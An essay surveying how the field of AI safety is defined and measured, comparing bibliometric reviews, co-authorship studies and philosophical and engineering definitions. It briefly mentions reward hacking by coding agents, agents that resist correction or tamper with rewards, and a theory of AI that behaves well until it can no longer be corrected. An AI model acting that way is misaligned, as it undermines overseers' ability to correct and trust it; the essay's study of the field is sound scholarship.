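In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted papers from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics they treated as parts of AI safety, including ethics and policy. Research on adversarial robustness was growing strongly, mainly because of near-term uses in areas such as transport and medicine. Reward hacking, which they classed as a long-term topic, got much less attention. By 2025 METR was finding it in ordinary tests of coding agents, so a problem classed as long-term can become a current one within a few years.

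In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) looked more closely at a smaller set of papers. They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search closed on 1 November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including the 2016 agenda and the ETHICS paper. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383.

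A map of the words that tend to occur together in these papers showed four clusters. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh compare each cluster with an older kind of safety work.

| Cluster | Typical concerns | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| People and society | Trust, accountability, assurance | Safety in aviation and medicine |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Control under constraints | Control theory |
| Supervised learning | Noise, outliers, accuracy on new data | Reliability engineering |
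| Adversarial attacks | Attacks on neural networks and defences against them | Cybersecurity |

They also sorted the papers into eight types of risk. From most papers to fewest, these were noise and outliers, lack of monitoring, system misspecification, lack of control enforcement, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks, changing data distributions, and undesirable behaviour. Their examples for the largest group include Hendrycks and Gimpel's anomaly-detection baseline. The smallest group contains work on agents that rewrite their own code, resist correction or tamper with their rewards, along with the few papers that deal directly with existential risk.

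This ranking understates how common alignment was, because Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences under "lack of control enforcement", the fourth-largest group. Still, most of the 383 papers clearly concern failures of present systems. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety extends a long engineering tradition, and that associating the field mainly with extinction is wrong.

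### What the databases leave out

The review shows that a large accident literature exists, but it does not reliably show that literature's share of all safety research. It excludes online forums and most preprints, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge, and people worried about extinction often publish there. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that such researchers gave Krueger three reasons for avoiding machine learning conferences: everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. According to Juric and colleagues, MIRI has withheld most of its work for security reasons.

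Suppose researchers had written 500 papers on accidents and 500 on catastrophe, and the databases held 80% of the accident papers but only 20% of the catastrophe papers. A search would find 400 and 100, and catastrophe papers would seem to make up a fifth of the field instead of half. Nobody knows the true percentages. The review's closing date was also too early to include most of the research on reward hacking and deception in language models.

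In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) describe an "AI safety epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future. They studied how the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. For example, a student might read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in a campus group, choose a career on the community's advice, and later build language models at a company while following safety research on the forums.

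This description fits many people in catastrophe-focused work. But Ahmed and colleagues identified the community by its interest in these ideas and deliberately excluded parallel communities, so they cannot show that a control engineer who works on accidents is an outsider to AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found engineering work by searching mostly in research databases, while Ahmed and colleagues found a concern with existential risk in a community built around it. Both descriptions can be accurate, but neither covers all of AI safety.

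### Who writes with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 both. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 people who had written or co-written at least two of the selected papers.

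They report that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stay within safety or within ethics. The figure is 73.5% for safety authors alone and 68.2% for ethics authors alone. The overall figure is higher than both because a tie between the fields lowers each field's own percentage but counts only once in the total. If there are X ties between the fields, safety has 0.735/0.265 × X, or 2.77X, internal ties, and ethics has 0.682/0.318 × X, or 2.14X. The overall share is then

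(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%.

The sum matches the reported figure, so the figure includes no ties to a third group. Yet 51% of the authors in the network had a mixed record. Roytburg and Miller therefore seem to have either left these people out of the calculation or assigned each to one side. Leaving them out would make the fields look more separate than they are.

Roytburg and Miller also found that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the general shape of the network, in which a few people write with many others, rather than from the division between the two fields.

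The share of author pairs within five steps of each other, where each step is a shared paper, is better evidence of a gap. It was 16.9% for pairs with one author from each field, compared with 21.5% after the field labels were shuffled. But it was only 15.0% for pairs of ethics authors, so ethics researchers were less connected to one another than to safety researchers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, fixed the main weakness of their earlier review by adding preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 from the two main AI ethics conferences, used a language model to score how far each paper engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as "disengaged". A paper gets the lowest engagement score if it never mentions the other field, and somebody writing about noisy photographs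 may have no reason to mention it, yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as deliberate refusal. Of the 163 papers that did engage, 59 tried to connect the two fields' problems and only 32 were openly confrontational.

### The split that nobody has measured

Co-authorship ties and engagement scores do not show whether accident research and catastrophe-focused work are separate fields. Roytburg and Miller count both as safety, with keywords that include "distributional shift", "out-of-distribution" and "AI robustness" as well as "existential risk", "power-seeking" and "AI deception". If anomaly detection specialists never wrote with deception specialists, the study would still record both groups as safety researchers writing with other safety researchers. The keyword list also puts "machine ethics" under ethics, although Hendrycks and Woodside treat it as a form of alignment.

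No published study seems to examine the split within safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes comparing research practices in at least 30 alignment papers from four areas, including robustness. Its pilot covers ten papers, only one of them on robustness.

Researchers could measure the split by sorting the safety papers in Roytburg and Miller's data into those on robustness and those on deception and existential risk, then looking at who writes with whom. They would need to compare the result with what random co-authorship would produce. If 80% of authors worked on accidents and 20% on catastrophe, and they chose co-authors at random, 68% of co-author pairs (0.8² + 0.2²) would still come from the same group.

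Sorting by keyword would also misclassify some people's purposes. It would put Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline with the accident papers, even though Hendrycks is concerned with existential risk. Anyone counting the members of each group first has to decide whether membership depends on a paper's subject, its methods or its author's reasons for writing it.

### Three conceptions of AI safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of the field it would be best to have. They compare three:

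- The Safety Conception includes any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI.
- The Catastrophic Conception includes only, or mainly, research on catastrophic harm from future systems.
- The Engineering Conception includes only research that uses the methods of safety engineering.

They want a definition to explain why recognised safety research belongs together and to help reduce harm in practice. They argue that the Safety Conception does both best. Work on anomaly detection and philosophical work on whether agents would seek power both aim to prevent harm, though they seem to have little else in common. The Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much work on robustness, which concerns present systems at least as much as future ones. The Engineering Conception would exclude theories of power-seeking and proposals to license models based on the computing power used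 to train them.

Their best example is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, a shared cause that a field studying only the bomb-making instructions would miss.

For their practical argument, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the three conceptions. The first ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The others automatically give low priority to some useful projects, so they should prevent less harm. In response to the worry that the first community would neglect extinction, they say it would still put preventing extinction first if that work prevented the most harm, though they suspect it would not.

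They therefore recommend that research on social and catastrophic harms appear at the same conferences, that companies not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders accept proposals that never mention catastrophe. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals, which cited a worry about misaligned AI, did not go that far.

### Problems with the broadest definition

The example of hate speech and bombs is convincing because the two harms share a cause, so one remedy might help with both. A shared aim is much weaker evidence that two topics belong to one field. Seat belts and vaccines both prevent deaths, but their designers have little to learn from each other. If a definition is meant to group people who can use each other's results, shared causes and methods matter more than a shared wish to prevent harm.

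The practical argument is also partly true by construction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community ranks projects by the harm they prevent, so it naturally prevents a great deal. A real community with the same broad label would have to compare a biased loan system with a small chance of extinction, and its members would disagree about the size of that chance. A narrower definition of "safety" also doesn't leave other harms unstudied if AI ethics has its own researchers and conferences.

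Their own definition, the Safety Conception, also depends on researchers' aims, a fault they find in the Catastrophic Conception. They object that two papers could describe similar experiments on present systems and only one would count as safety research, because only that one connected its results to future systems. But under the Safety Conception, if one team builds an anomaly detector to reduce waste in a biscuit factory and another builds the same detector to stop a surgical robot, only the second is doing safety research. Anyone choosing a detector would care how well it works, not why it was built.

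The definition is broad, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini leave out work that mainly concerns legitimate power, or justice for people whom AI has already harmed. Work on redress for a loan that AI wrongly refused would therefore belong to another field.

### Safety in a particular use

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines safety as a condition to achieve rather than a field of research. The condition is "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI" (*On the Meaning of AI Safety*, 2024). Because the definition refers to use, safety depends on the setting. A diagnostic tool might be safe in a hospital whose doctors can spot its mistakes and unsafe in one that bought it to make up for a staff shortage. The word "unacceptable" makes the definition partly political, because the people exposed to a risk should help decide whether it is worth taking.

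Habli counts discrimination and threats to democratic institutions as harms, and wants AI safety to be "expansive and specific". The definition sets no limit on the size of a harm, so it also covers extinction. But Habli criticises "an unhealthy fixation on existential threats", and the method is poorly suited to assessing them. An engineer can estimate how often a car will misread a "slow down" sign in fog. Estimating failure rates is much harder for a general-purpose model with no stated purpose. Dobbe made the same objection.

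Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" has gradually spread beyond its older engineering meaning, which covered harm to health, property and the environment. It now also includes milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing, and what they consider new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and existential risk. They see benefits, including fuller risk assessments, but warn that treating everything as a safety issue could make the word useless. They cite the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also having to prevent discrimination and retrain people who lose their jobs.

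Calling extinction a new kind of harm is odd, since preventing deaths is the oldest concern of safety engineering. Fearnley and Habli reply, in effect, that existential risk also includes the loss of human agency. That fairly describes some scenarios, but in others only the scale and cause of the harm are new.

Policymakers also use the word "safety" in conflicting ways. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, compares SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic harm, with the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which includes discrimination under safety. A model could satisfy either one and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a "boundary object", an idea that lets groups cooperate without agreeing on its exact meaning.

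### Three works under five definitions

To make the definitions easier to compare, the table applies them to Hendrycks and Gimpel's anomaly-detection baseline, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit of accuracy gaps in commercial gender-classification software), and Bostrom's theory that an AI might behave well until people can no longer correct it. The last row treats the description by Ahmed and colleagues as a definition, though they did not intend it as one.

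| What counts as AI safety | Anomaly detector | Bias audit | Theory of deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that aims to prevent any harm from AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work that aims to prevent future catastrophe | Only if the results will carry over to future systems | No | Yes |
| Work that uses safety engineering | Yes | Yes, as a way to identify hazards | No |
| Work that helps keep the risk of a particular use acceptable (Habli) | Yes, once it protects a system with a known use | Yes | Doubtful, because it describes a hazard but no particular use |
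| Work by the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe | Depends on who wrote it | Probably not | Yes |

The engineering definition includes the audit of faulty software but not the theory about an AI that deceives its makers, which many people would consider the central problem of AI safety. The catastrophe definition does the reverse. The broadest definition includes all three works, and would also cover studies of privacy, misinformation and data centres' energy use.

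The anomaly detector can fit every definition, though it fits some only under certain conditions. That may be why people on both sides claim such work as their own. Whether it fits the catastrophe definition depends on what detectors will be able to do. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* assumes they will be capable enough when it lists "emergent goals" among the hazards that monitoring research should help to identify. The poor results on CoinRun count against that assumption for the detectors tested so far, but better detectors could fit without any change in the definition.

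### The case for "existential safety"

Another option is to keep the broad meaning of "AI safety" and use "existential safety" for work on extinction and permanent loss of control. Krueger and Critch have both used the latter term.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worry that tying AI safety to extinction drives away researchers with other motives, misleads the public about the field, and makes people who doubt the extinction scenarios resist safety measures in general. Giving those scenarios their own name would answer much of this complaint. It would also help people who fear extinction, because a company could less easily present a fall in ordinary errors as progress against extinction risk.

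Harding and Kirk-Giannini oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name. Wang adds that a phrase about the safety of all humanity can hide political choices, such as whether competition with China makes people safer or less safe.

Separation has also caused problems. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports complaints from language researchers that newcomers from the safety community ignore academic conferences and reinvent existing methods. Juric and colleagues warned in 2020 that publishing on blogs made this more likely.

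But research can have its own label without being a separate discipline, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves accept that one piece of work can belong to several fields. An anomaly detector could count as both ordinary safety research and existential safety research if its authors explained how it might help with each. Fearnley and Habli similarly urge researchers to be explicit about what they mean by safety.
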